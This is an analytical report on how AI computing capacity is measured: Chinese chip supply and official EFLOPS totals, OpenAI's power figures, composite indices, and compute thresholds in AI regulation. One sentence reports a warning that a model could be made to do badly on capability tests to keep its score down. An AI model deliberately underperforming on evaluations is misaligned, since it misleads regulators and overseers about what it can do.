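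The stockpile of foreign memory should run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100e in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Measured by total memory bandwidth, it would reach 3.2%. Huawei could also use more of the slower memory that is already in half of this year's chips, but chips with slower memory suit fewer tasks.

The shortage may ease by 2030. Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic case, expanded Chinese memory production would let Huawei make 12 to 18 million H100e that year, still well below Nvidia's expected output for 2028. Export policy could change China's position sooner. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, estimates that if the United States allowed 3 million H200s into China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Counting each H200 as one H100e, those imports would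 be over three times Huawei's output for the year.

The same think tank claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 wouldn't bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. This looks exaggerated, because a hundred times Epoch AI's figure for Huawei's production in 2026 would be 88 million H100e, close to what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Huawei has no prospect of such an increase, so the general point about supply still holds.

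Although chips are scarce, they don't always get much use. ABC Color cites an estimate by the Chinese technology company Tencent that GPUs in China's computing centres average less than 30% utilisation. Software is one likely reason. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia's, despite help from Huawei engineers. Better software, unlike extra electricity, could therefore give China more useful computing from the chips it already has.

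### China's official totals in EFLOPS

The Chinese government publishes national totals for computing power in EFLOPS, or 10¹⁸ operations per second. *智能算力服务研究报告（2026年）* (2026), by the state research academy CAICT, explains that these statistics distinguish general computing, "intelligent" computing for AI, and supercomputing. Only the AI total is comparable with Epoch AI's figures.

The number format is the main difficulty. Xinhua, the state news agency, gives 2,185 EFLOPS of AI computing at the end of June 2026 and specifies 16-bit operations. The H100's 16-bit rating is therefore the right one for the conversion:

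> 2,185 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 989 × 10¹² ≈ 2.2 million H100e

Using the H100's 8-bit rating would wrongly give 1.1 million. The conversion also assumes that Chinese officials count speeds without sparsity. If they use the higher ratings that chip makers publish for sparse arithmetic, the correct figure would be 1.1 million.

Older targets use yet another number format. Hanso (2025) reports a national goal of 300 EFLOPS for 2025, stated in 32-bit operations. A chip usually performs at most half as many 32-bit operations per second as lower-precision ones, so comparing 2,185 with 300 greatly overstates how far China has exceeded its target.

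| Date | Official AI total (EFLOPS) | Million H100e, if all at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | 788 | 0.8 |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 |
| End of March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.9 |
| End of June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 |

The first figure comes from an industry ministry speech reported in Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025), and the third comes from the same ministry, as reported in Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). Xinhua reports annual growth of 177%, which exactly matches the change between the first and last rows, so those two figures are on the same basis. This 2.8-fold increase is slightly faster than the growth Epoch AI reports for the world's stock.

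The year-end figure is from another agency, the National Data Administration, and appears in CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). It implies that China added about 810,000 H100e in six months. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made only about 530,000 H100e in all of 2025, and official Nvidia exports to China had paused. Some of the increase may be chips bought earlier and installed late, but it is at least as likely that the National Data Administration used a broader count. Growth calculated by comparing rows from different agencies is therefore unreliable.

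The size of the official total is plausible. It is about 7% of the extrapolated world stock of roughly 32 million H100e for mid-2026, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 10% for China, and it lies within ChinaTalk's range. Chips sold but not yet installed could explain some of the difference between the two shares, as could private clusters missing from the official count.

Officials report 146,000 petaflops (146 EFLOPS) of AI computing in the Horinger New Area, according to ABC Color. If that figure uses 16-bit speeds, it equals about 148,000 H100e, and Huawei's site would account for 55% of it by Epoch AI's estimate. If it uses 8-bit speeds, it equals about 74,000 H100e, which is less than Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's site alone. Either the local figure uses 16-bit speeds, like the national one, or Epoch AI's estimate is too high.

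The assumed numerical precision also affects comparisons with American sites. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, likens Inner Mongolia's 277 EFLOPS of AI computing to xAI's Colossus 1 campus. At 16 bits, 277 EFLOPS is about 280,000 H100e, 40% more than Colossus 1 had in February 2025. At 8 bits, it would be about 140,000 H100e, 30% less than Colossus 1 had.

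## OpenAI's compute reported in gigawatts

OpenAI reports its compute in gigawatts. This avoids the ambiguity of an EFLOPS total given without a number format, but readers have to work out the computing speed themselves. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, reports that the company had 0.2 GW of compute in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), no other frontier developer has directly disclosed its power capacity over time.

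### Threefold growth in power, fourfold growth in compute

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes these figures as a tripling of power in both 2024 and 2025. It estimates that OpenAI's compute grew faster than its power, about fourfold a year, because newer chips do more work per watt. Dividing 4 by 3 gives an efficiency gain of about 1.33-fold a year.

The year-by-year estimates in H100e come from the AI Chip Users explorer, Epoch AI's dataset on how much computing the leading developers use:

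| End of year | Power | Compute (H100e) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 643 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | 917 |

Efficiency rose by 25% in 2024 and by 43% in 2025, when Blackwell chips arrived. These gains depend on Epoch AI's assumption that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, since OpenAI hasn't published which chips it uses. The power figures are also rough, especially the first. If 0.2 GW is rounded, the true value could be from 0.15 to 0.25 GW, and power growth in 2024 could be from 2.2-fold to 4.3-fold.

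A small difference in yearly growth becomes a large one over five years:

| Years | Power, growing 3-fold | Compute, growing 4-fold | Compute ÷ power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 9 | 16 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 27 | 64 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 81 | 256 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 243 | 1,024 | 4.2 |

Treating growth in power as growth in compute would give an estimate that is 25% too low after one year and 76% too low after five.

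OpenAI can't keep up either rate for that long. If its power tripled every year for five more years, it would reach about 460 GW, over eight times the average draw of all the world's data centres in 2025. In a memo described by Quartz (2026), OpenAI told investors that it expected to reach only 30 GW by 2030. That is 16 times the 2025 figure, which means growing 1.7-fold a year. If efficiency also kept improving 1.33-fold a year, OpenAI's compute would grow 66-fold by 2030.

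Friar writes that OpenAI's revenue "directly tracks available compute", which holds if compute is measured by power but not if it is measured by computing speed. By her figures, annualised revenue was close to $10 billion per gigawatt in each year from 2023 to 2025. But annualised revenue per H100e fell from about $19,000 to $11,000 over the same period.

### Why companies quote gigawatts

Companies build and rent data centres by the megawatt. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* that a single lease from August 2026 covers 10 GW. OpenAI also announced its partnership with Nvidia as a plan to deploy 10 GW of compute. Even a contract that names the chip can give its size in megawatts. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) describes an agreement for 457 MW of AMD's MI455X chips over six years.

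Grid operators and regulators also use gigawatts, and they make their decisions early in a project. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* traces the history of the Abilene site, the first in OpenAI's Stargate building programme. The developer, Crusoe, applied for a permit to build a 360 MW power plant there five months before OpenAI announced Stargate in January 2025. This was also before Blackwell chips went on sale, around the end of 2024. In Northern Virginia, the wait for a grid connection has grown from two years to as much as seven, long enough for several generations of chips to be released and replaced.

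OpenAI also wants to keep its choice of chips open, and Friar says that its contracts are flexible across providers and types of hardware. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) lists Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Cerebras among OpenAI's partners. OpenAI now also has its own inference chip, Jalapeño, which it promotes by throughput per kilowatt. This is a sensible measure for a buyer that has already secured its electricity and wants to get as much work from it as possible.

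### What the gigawatts leave out

Without the type of chip, a figure in gigawatts gives only a wide range for compute. Using Epoch AI's values for IT power per chip, 1.9 GW could support any of the following:

| If every chip were | IT power per chip | Compute on 1.9 GW |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.93 kW | 0.65 million H100e |
| H100 | 1.45 kW | 1.3 million H100e |
| B200, in a GB200 system | 2.09 kW | 2.3 million H100e |

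The range is even wider for future sites. Epoch AI estimates that Stargate's seven US sites, with over 9 GW of planned capacity, will be able to power 20 million H100e. That is about 2,200 H100e per megawatt, more than twice OpenAI's average at the end of 2025. This density is plausible for Rubin chips, but with the 2025 mix of chips the same sites would hold only about 8 million H100e.

According to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company had already passed its goal of securing 10 GW in the United States by 2029. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) explains that "securing" means signing contracts, so the total includes capacity not yet in operation. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* adds that OpenAI signed 3 of the 10 GW in the preceding 90 days, more than it had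 in operation at the end of 2025. That same spring, OpenAI paused a project in the United Kingdom and dropped one in Norway. When Epoch AI surveyed all seven Stargate sites, only Abilene was in operation, at about 0.6 GW.

Some of OpenAI's planned capacity is firmer than the rest. Fortune (2025) put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion for 30 GW. Five months later, Kim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that it had "identified" just over 8 GW and had another 14 GW in view, which leaves about 8 GW of the 30 unaccounted for. Adding up announcements doesn't settle the total, because a chip deal and a building lease may cover the same capacity.

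OpenAI does not appear to have published its operating capacity for 2026. Epoch AI cites third-party forecasts of 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in court that the year's compute budget was $50 billion. This is about three times the 2025 figure, so OpenAI could at least afford to triple its power again.

Friar also doesn't specify whether the 1.9 GW is IT power or facility power. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that it is IT power, partly because the technology industry usually quotes power that way. If the figure is facility power, OpenAI had up to 30% less compute, or about 1.2 million H100e. Epoch AI also argues that this lower number fits less well with OpenAI's spending on cloud computing. This argument is weak because the estimate from spending has a 90% interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million H100e, which includes 1.2 million.

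It is unclear whether the 1.9 GW figure includes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, which OpenAI doesn't control. Epoch AI thinks the figure probably excludes them. Counting them could raise OpenAI's total by as much as a quarter.

### The AI Chip Users explorer

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers five developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. It counts the chips each developer uses, whoever owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Google and Meta own large numbers of chips but use many of them for advertising, recommendations or cloud customers, so Epoch AI has to guess how much their AI laboratories get.

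For OpenAI, Epoch AI starts from the disclosed 1,900 MW. It allows for rounding, errors and the chance that the figure is facility power, and gets a median of 1,950 MW of IT power. It divides this among Nvidia's chip generations in proportion to the power needed to run the chips of each generation sold each year, with a lag of about one quarter between sale and use. For instance, if Nvidia sold a million H100s at 1,500 watts each and a million A100s at 1,000 watts each in a year, 60% of the megawatts OpenAI added that year would go to H100s. Epoch AI divides each generation's share by the IT power per chip to get the number of chips, converts these numbers to H100e and adds them up. It repeats the calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs to get a range.

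The power method gives 1.74 million H100e for the end of 2025. A separate estimate, based on the $16.3 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing that year and typical rental prices, gives 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 H100e and the power method 384,000. By the spending method, OpenAI's compute grew only 3.2-fold in 2025, hardly faster than its power. Epoch AI prefers the power method because it needs fewer assumptions. The spending estimates are too uncertain to confirm or rule out fourfold growth.

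Anthropic is the rival whose estimate depends most directly on a power figure:

| End of 2025 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic relative to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.9 GW | 1.4 GW | 74% |
| Compute, median | 1.74 million H100e | 1.19 million H100e | 68% |
| Compute, 90% interval | 1.25–2.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | |
| Cloud spending in 2025 | $16.3 billion | $6.8 billion | 42% |

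The 1.4 GW figure comes from a memo to investors in which OpenAI argued that it had a lead over Anthropic in computing. Epoch AI therefore allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. It assumes that about half of Anthropic's power goes to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide 754 H100e per megawatt, and the rest to chips that provide 977. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

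Anthropic's low spending is harder to explain. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and its Amazon and Google chips are probably cheaper to rent than Nvidia's. OpenAI may also have overestimated Anthropic's capacity, although the Trainium2 chips at New Carlisle alone account for about 470,000 H100e.

The explorer's latest estimates are for December 2025, so they don't include some large changes since then. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which added about 280,000 H100e, nearly a quarter of Anthropic's previous total.

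### From a developer's chips to its final training runs

A developer splits its computing between inference and research and development (R&D). R&D includes running experiments, generating synthetic training data, training models that are never released, and doing the final training runs for those that are. At OpenAI, R&D used about half of all computing in 2025, or roughly 900,000 H100e by the end of the year.

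Final training runs get a small part of that. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies:

| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

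All three shares are under 30%. The spending of the two Chinese companies comes from the documents they filed before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of their final runs from training compute:

> cost = training compute ÷ (rated speed per chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs $2.2 million, assuming a rated speed of 989 trillion operations per second, 25% utilisation and a price of $2 per chip-hour. Denain and Wu used ranges of 15–35% for utilisation in most training and $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. They matched each company's spending with the models it released one quarter later, because work on a model comes before its release.

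The MiniMax share is the least certain. It depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. At the upper end, that model would account for 36% of MiniMax's R&D compute spending. There is also little evidence about leading laboratories, because OpenAI is the only one of the three at the frontier and its figure covers a single year.

These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations, because experiments waste more chip time on waiting, failed jobs and debugging. If final runs achieved twice the utilisation of other research, they would account for about 17% of operations at OpenAI, compared with 9.6% of spending, and 37% at MiniMax, compared with 22.6%.

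If final runs still took about 10% of OpenAI's research spending in 2025, they got only about 5% of its computing:

> 1.74 million H100e × 50% × 10% ≈ 87,000 H100e

This figure is an average over a year, based on the capacity OpenAI had by the end of 2025. A single three-month run could have used four times as many chips, about 350,000 H100e, if OpenAI had trained nothing else for release that year.

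Every share in this calculation can change, so more power doesn't have to mean a larger training run. Research took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 but only half in 2025. As a result, spending on research compute grew from $5 billion to about $8 billion, or 1.6-fold, while power more than tripled. Each dollar bought more computing in 2025, but OpenAI had to divide that computing among all its experiments and models. The largest run may have shrunk, if the estimates for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are right.

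The world's chip stock is an even worse guide to the size of training runs. The five developers in the explorer probably used less than half of the operational stock at the end of 2025, and much of the rest went to recommendation systems, smaller developers and other kinds of AI.

Training runs can also grow without new chips. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has increased about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, though it expects runs longer than about nine months to be uneconomic. A developer could also take chips from other work. All of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025, running at 20% of their rated 8-bit speed, could have performed about 5 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, ten times the estimate for Grok 4. But OpenAI would have had to stop its experiments and stop serving about a billion users.

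## One headline figure or three separate gauges

Gigawatts work as a headline figure for OpenAI only if readers don't mistake them for computing speed, and the figures in the other cases can be misread in similar ways. The table sorts the disagreements between figures by cause. Some disagreements are real, usually because some chips are better than others, while the rest come from accounting and disappear once the figures cover the same equipment, date and number format.

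| Case | What the gauges showed | Why they differed | Real or accounting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World chip stock | New computing speed doubled every 7 months, or every 9 | Only one trend includes the surge of 2023 | Accounting (date) |
| Chip generations | The B300 is 2.3 times as efficient as the A100, or 13.7 times | Both at 16 bits, or 4 bits against 16 | Mostly accounting (number format) |
| Training runs | Compute grew 5-fold a year, power 2.1-fold | Better chips, fewer bits, longer runs | Mostly real |
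| World power | 10 GW, or 30 GW | Chips alone, or whole facilities slightly later | Accounting (boundary and date) |
| Largest site | Colossus 2 led in compute, New Carlisle in IT power | Amazon's chips are less efficient | Real, but the lead in power is within the error |
| Horinger | 7% of Colossus 2's compute, 18% of its power | Huawei's chips and servers are less efficient | Real |
| OpenAI | Power grew 3-fold a year, compute about 4-fold | Newer chips | Probably real |

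Differences in how computing is counted can produce larger gaps than real differences between systems. Changing the number format multiplies the B300's advantage over the A100 by six, while Horinger needs 2.5 times as much power per H100e as Colossus 2. Labelling figures with the counting method is enough to remove the first kind of gap, but real gaps compound over time. Between GPT-3 and Grok 3, training compute grew about 1,100-fold while power grew only 23-fold.

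The evidence for the real gaps is strongest at Colossus 2, where SpaceX disclosed both the chips and the power. Epoch AI calculated compute from power for OpenAI, and probably for Horinger.

### The case for a single figure

A single number is easy to remember and compare. The OECD says that composite indices are much easier to interpret than a common trend across many separate indicators, but warns that users often misread them because they can't see how the number was calculated.

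Worldwide, compute stock, efficiency and power have all grown every year in the data covered here, so any of them would support the claim that AI computing is expanding fast. Rankings by compute and by IT power often match too. In six of the eleven periods since August 2024, the same data centre held both records.

Training compute could serve as the headline figure because research links it to AI capability. Scaling laws relate a model's training compute to how well it predicts text, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) calls training compute a useful proxy for capability because it also tracks benchmark results.

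Training compute is only loosely linked to what a model can do. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) points out that scaling laws hold well only for prediction error during initial training, and that many practical abilities improve erratically. It also notes that Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. This comparison supports the point but exaggerates it, because training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion, so Falcon had 22 times as many parameters but used only about 5 times as much compute.

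### Training compute and effective compute

Training compute is a practical headline figure because a developer can calculate it before training starts. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, add that it tracks cost and that a cloud provider can verify it without learning how the model works. But the public doesn't have the information that developers and cloud providers have, which is why there are so few estimates for models released in 2026.

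It is also unclear which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only the initial training run because, they argue, later fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute. The largest figure they knew of was about 14%, apart from one small robotics model. This reasoning is now out of date. If Grok 4 had the same initial training as Grok 3, Epoch AI's estimates imply that about 30% of Grok 4's compute went on reinforcement learning.

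The larger problem is that training compute describes only one model. It leaves out experiments and all the computing used to serve users. It can also fall while a developer's chip stock grows, as probably happened when OpenAI moved from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

Effective compute tries to correct for better algorithms. It is the training compute that a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with the methods of a chosen reference model or year:

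> effective compute = training compute × efficiency of the algorithms relative to the reference

If each year training compute grows 5-fold and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. After three years it is 3,375 times as high, and algorithms account for a factor of 27.

The second factor is hard to measure. DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B on benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute, so with Llama as the reference, its effective compute is 11 times its actual compute. The two models came out five months apart. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, they should have improved only 1.6-fold in that time. Either DeepSeek's methods were far ahead of Meta's, or the benchmarks overstate how good its model is.

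Any measure that adjusts for performance depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. For example, Epoch AI finds that the cost of running (not training) a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

Heim and Koessler think that effective compute could become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance. For now they recommend it only for use inside companies, because outsiders lack the data and there is no agreed performance measure. They also warn that a company could make a model do badly on the chosen tests to keep the model's score down.

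Even a perfect measure of effective compute would be the wrong headline figure for the scale of AI computing, because it rises when a researcher finds a better training method, without any increase in chips or electricity use.

### H100e and gigawatts

H100e is the best candidate for measuring the amount of hardware because it works for a single site, a company or the whole world. But it counts only rated 8-bit speed, so it misses much of the recent growth in agentic inference capacity that Epoch AI reports.

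The H100-equivalent (H100e) will also become dated as number formats change. According to Epoch AI, new formats have taken three to four years to come into widespread use. Chips with 4-bit arithmetic for AI went on sale around the end of 2024, so 4 bits could be standard by about 2028. The H100 has no 4-bit mode. If analysts compared its 8-bit speed with a B300's 4-bit speed, the B300 would count as 7.6 H100e instead of 2.5, and the measured world stock would jump even if no new chips were delivered.

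A figure in gigawatts doesn't depend on the number format, and outsiders can check it against cooling equipment, permits and grid connections. It is the natural headline figure for an electricity company, but a poor one for computing speed, because readers would also need to know the type of chip and whether the figure covers the whole building.

### How weights hide a fall

An analyst could combine all three gauges in a composite index. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, breaks this task into steps. The analyst puts the indicators on a common scale, gives each a weight and adds or multiplies them. The handbook covers eight ways of setting weights, from statistical methods to public opinion, and compares the rankings that several of them produce for the same index of national technology.

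The simplest index is a weighted average, in which a gain in one part can cancel out a loss in another. Horinger's projected expansion between December 2026 and February 2028 is an example. Set each gauge to 100 at the start and give all three the same weight:

| | December 2026 | February 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 100 | 136 |
| Power | 100 | 163 |
| Efficiency | 100 | 83 |
| Average | 100 | 127 |

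The averaged index rises 27%, and a reader who sees only that figure can't tell that the site will do 17% less computing per watt. Giving efficiency more weight would make the index rise less, but the reader still couldn't tell that efficiency had fallen.

The weights can also decide a ranking. In early November 2026, New Carlisle had 74% of Colossus 2's compute and 110% of its IT power. If an index of those two gauges sets Colossus 2 to 100, New Carlisle ranks first whenever compute has a weight below 27%. If the index sets New Carlisle to 100 instead, New Carlisle ranks first only when that weight is below 20%. At a weight of 23%, whichever site is set to 100 ranks second, so changing the reference site reverses the ranking even though the buildings and chips are the same.

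Multiplying the gauges instead of adding them removes the dependence on the reference site, and it makes it harder for a strong gauge to offset a very weak one. But these three gauges are linked by the identity compute = efficiency × power, so their geometric mean reduces to a single gauge:

> (compute × efficiency × power)^(1/3) = (compute × compute)^(1/3) = compute^(2/3)

The resulting index measures compute on a compressed scale, so two sites with the same compute get the same score even if one uses 2.5 times as much electricity.

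The handbook also covers non-compensatory methods, which rank candidates by comparing them on each criterion instead of averaging their scores. Colossus 2 would beat New Carlisle by two gauges to one. That result is less convincing than it looks, because Colossus 2's speed counts twice: it helps Colossus 2 win on both compute and efficiency.

A composite index can still be useful when its parts have no common unit. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score for a model. Epoch AI acknowledges that a score on its own is "an abstract number", and publishes a chart that converts it back into expected benchmark results. Chip stock, hardware efficiency and power already have concrete units, so there is less reason to convert them into an abstract score.

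### The case for three gauges

Each gauge measures something with different limits. Compute stock depends on how many chips factories can make, and at Huawei memory supply is the tightest constraint. Efficiency depends on chip design and manufacturing, while power depends on grid connections, turbines and permits. A merged figure would not show which of these limits is about to stop growth.

Forecasts need to separate growth in power from growth in efficiency. If the electricity supply stopped growing, compute could grow only as fast as efficiency, perhaps 25–40% a year, and only if owners replaced their old chips. If efficiency stalled instead, compute could still double every year for as long as power did. The headline growth rate could be the same in both cases until the limit was reached.

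People also disagree about which limit will matter most. Several of Epoch AI's researchers argue that electricity is less of a bottleneck in the United States than most people think. Anyone who gave power a fixed weight in an index would be assuming an answer to that unsettled dispute.

Chips and power also have different lead times. Nvidia has released a new chip generation about every two years since 2020, while a grid connection can take up to seven years. Planned power is therefore an early but unreliable sign of future compute, and a single total for today's computing would not include it.

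Separate gauges also allow cross-checks. When Epoch AI projected the number of large models up to 2030, it started with trends in spending on the largest training runs and then calculated the total power all the projected runs would need. The total for 2030 was unreasonably high in two of its three scenarios, which a projection in dollars alone would not have shown, so Epoch AI lowered the spending assumptions.

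Agreement between two estimates is weaker evidence when one of them has a flexible input. One ChinaTalk writer counted the supply of chips available to China, including rented foreign capacity, and estimated 2.7 million H100e. Another, who hadn't seen that number, started from the demand for AI services and got 2.8 million. The second writer calculated a minimum need of 558,000 H100e and divided it by an assumed 20% utilisation of the whole fleet. That writer's own range for utilisation is 10–30%, which gives 1.9 to 5.6 million. The match therefore does little to confirm the supply estimate, though a demand figure outside that range would have cast doubt on it.

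### Whether efficiency adds information

Efficiency is compute divided by power, which is one objection to using three gauges. If a source gives both compute and power for the same equipment, date and number format, readers can calculate the efficiency themselves, and a third figure adds nothing.

Published figures seldom match so neatly, and an independent efficiency figure can reveal the mismatch. Dividing the 10 GW of January 2026 by 15 million H100e gives about 670 watts per H100e, close to the H100's TDP, while dividing 30 GW by 20 million H100e gives 1,500 watts. Data sheets therefore make it possible to distinguish chip power from facility power even when the headline figures aren't labelled.

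For many sites, there is direct evidence of either chip stock or power, but not both. An independent figure for hardware efficiency makes it possible to estimate the other, as at New Carlisle.

Dividing total computing capacity by total power gives the average efficiency of old and new chips together. OpenAI is estimated to have had 917 H100e per megawatt at the end of 2025, but about 1,040 for the capacity it added that year. The second figure is the better starting point for predicting how much computing capacity the next gigawatt will provide. Calculating computing speed per dollar would also require prices.

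The objection does show that the three gauges contain only two independent facts about any one site. Efficiency is worth reporting separately when it comes from specifications or measurements. When someone has divided compute by power to get it, the figure should be labelled as calculated, because it can't be used to check either of those numbers.

### What the law measures

European and American rules have used separate quantities for separate purposes:

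| Rule | Quantity | Threshold | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Training compute | 10²⁵ FLOP | Presume that a model poses systemic risk |
| EU AI Act, Annex XI | Training compute and energy, as separate items | None | Technical documentation |
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | Installed IT power | 500 kW | Yearly reports on data centres |
| US Executive Order 14110, models | Training compute | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biology | Reports to the government |
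| US Executive Order 14110, clusters | Computing speed | 10²⁰ operations per second | Reports to the government |

Under the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The developer may argue that its model doesn't pose such risks. The Commission can designate models below the threshold, using criteria such as capabilities and the number of users.

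Annex XI requires developers to document, among other things, a model's training compute, training time and known or estimated energy consumption. Listing these separately is useful because compute alone doesn't determine energy use. At Llama 3.1 405B's energy use per FLOP, 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 9 to 10 GWh. B200s running at 8 bits with the same utilisation would need roughly a third of that. But a developer that doesn't know its energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources it used, and then the compute and energy figures aren't independent. Developers also provide the documents to regulators on request, not to the public.

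The 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, had separate thresholds for models and for the clusters that could train them. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that the order and the EU Act set their thresholds for different purposes. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, by the US law firm Fenwick, stresses that the order's duties applied to certain clusters themselves. It covered machines in one data centre with network links above 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum speed of 10²⁰ operations per second. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at that threshold would take 29 days to train a model that reached the model threshold.

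The cluster rule didn't name a number format, which left its scope unclear:

| Chips and rating | Chips needed for 10²⁰ operations per second | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 101,000 | about 147 MW |
| H100, 8-bit | 50,500 | about 73 MW |
| B300, 4-bit | 6,700 | about 15 MW |

The words "theoretical maximum" suggest the highest rating. On that reading, new chips would have brought smaller and smaller data centres under the rule without anyone deciding to lower the threshold.

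### The dispute over compute thresholds

Hooker calls thresholds based on training compute "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She writes that no government has justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations over some other number. Better data and training methods make small models more capable, and extra computing when a model is used can change its risks without adding to its training compute. The rules also don't specify how to count operations when a model uses fewer bits or activates only some of its parameters.

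The US threshold for biology supports her argument. The protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold without clearly posing more risk than earlier models. A developer could also have avoided this lower threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

Hooker proposes that regulators examine the top 5–10% of each year's models, ranked by an index of several measures. This cutoff would adapt to progress without new legislation. But someone would have to set the index's weights, which is difficult for any composite index. A developer also could not know before training whether its model would fall in the top group, because that depends on what its competitors release.

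Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what the thresholds are for. They argue that training compute should be a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, and that tests of those models should then determine which safeguards they need. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise assigns different functions to compute, capability and risk thresholds, and argues that compute alone should never determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

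Heim and Koessler also object to the AI Act telling the Commission to consider "increased hardware efficiency" when it updates the threshold. Better hardware makes a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP cheaper, so more developers can afford one, but it doesn't make the model more dangerous. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $22 million on H100s. If performance per dollar grows 40–49% a year, the cost falls to $3–4 million after five years. Confusing hardware efficiency with training compute could lead a regulator to move the threshold for the wrong reason.

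The filter works only if the most capable models use the most compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended the thresholds by saying that this had consistently been true of frontier language models. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 are now evidence against it. By the available estimates, GPT-5 passed the EU threshold but would have fallen below the American one. DeepSeek-V3 was below both, although it was as capable as a Llama model that was above the EU threshold.

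Later critics have described other ways round a threshold. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 taxonomy of governance methods, fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of initial training, and a developer can use a large model's output to train a smaller one that stays below the limit. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that thresholds give companies another reason to use less compute.

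Computing during use is the hardest of these to regulate. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that it could make a model below the threshold as capable as those above it. However, a model at the level of GPT-4 probably could not make good use of 100,000 times its normal computing without new research. A threshold that included computing during use would depend on how people use the model, which its developer doesn't fully control.

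A fixed threshold could also catch too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10²⁶. Epoch AI's median projection is that 235 models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, with scenarios ranging from 61 to 528. In June 2026, only three models were publicly known to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP.

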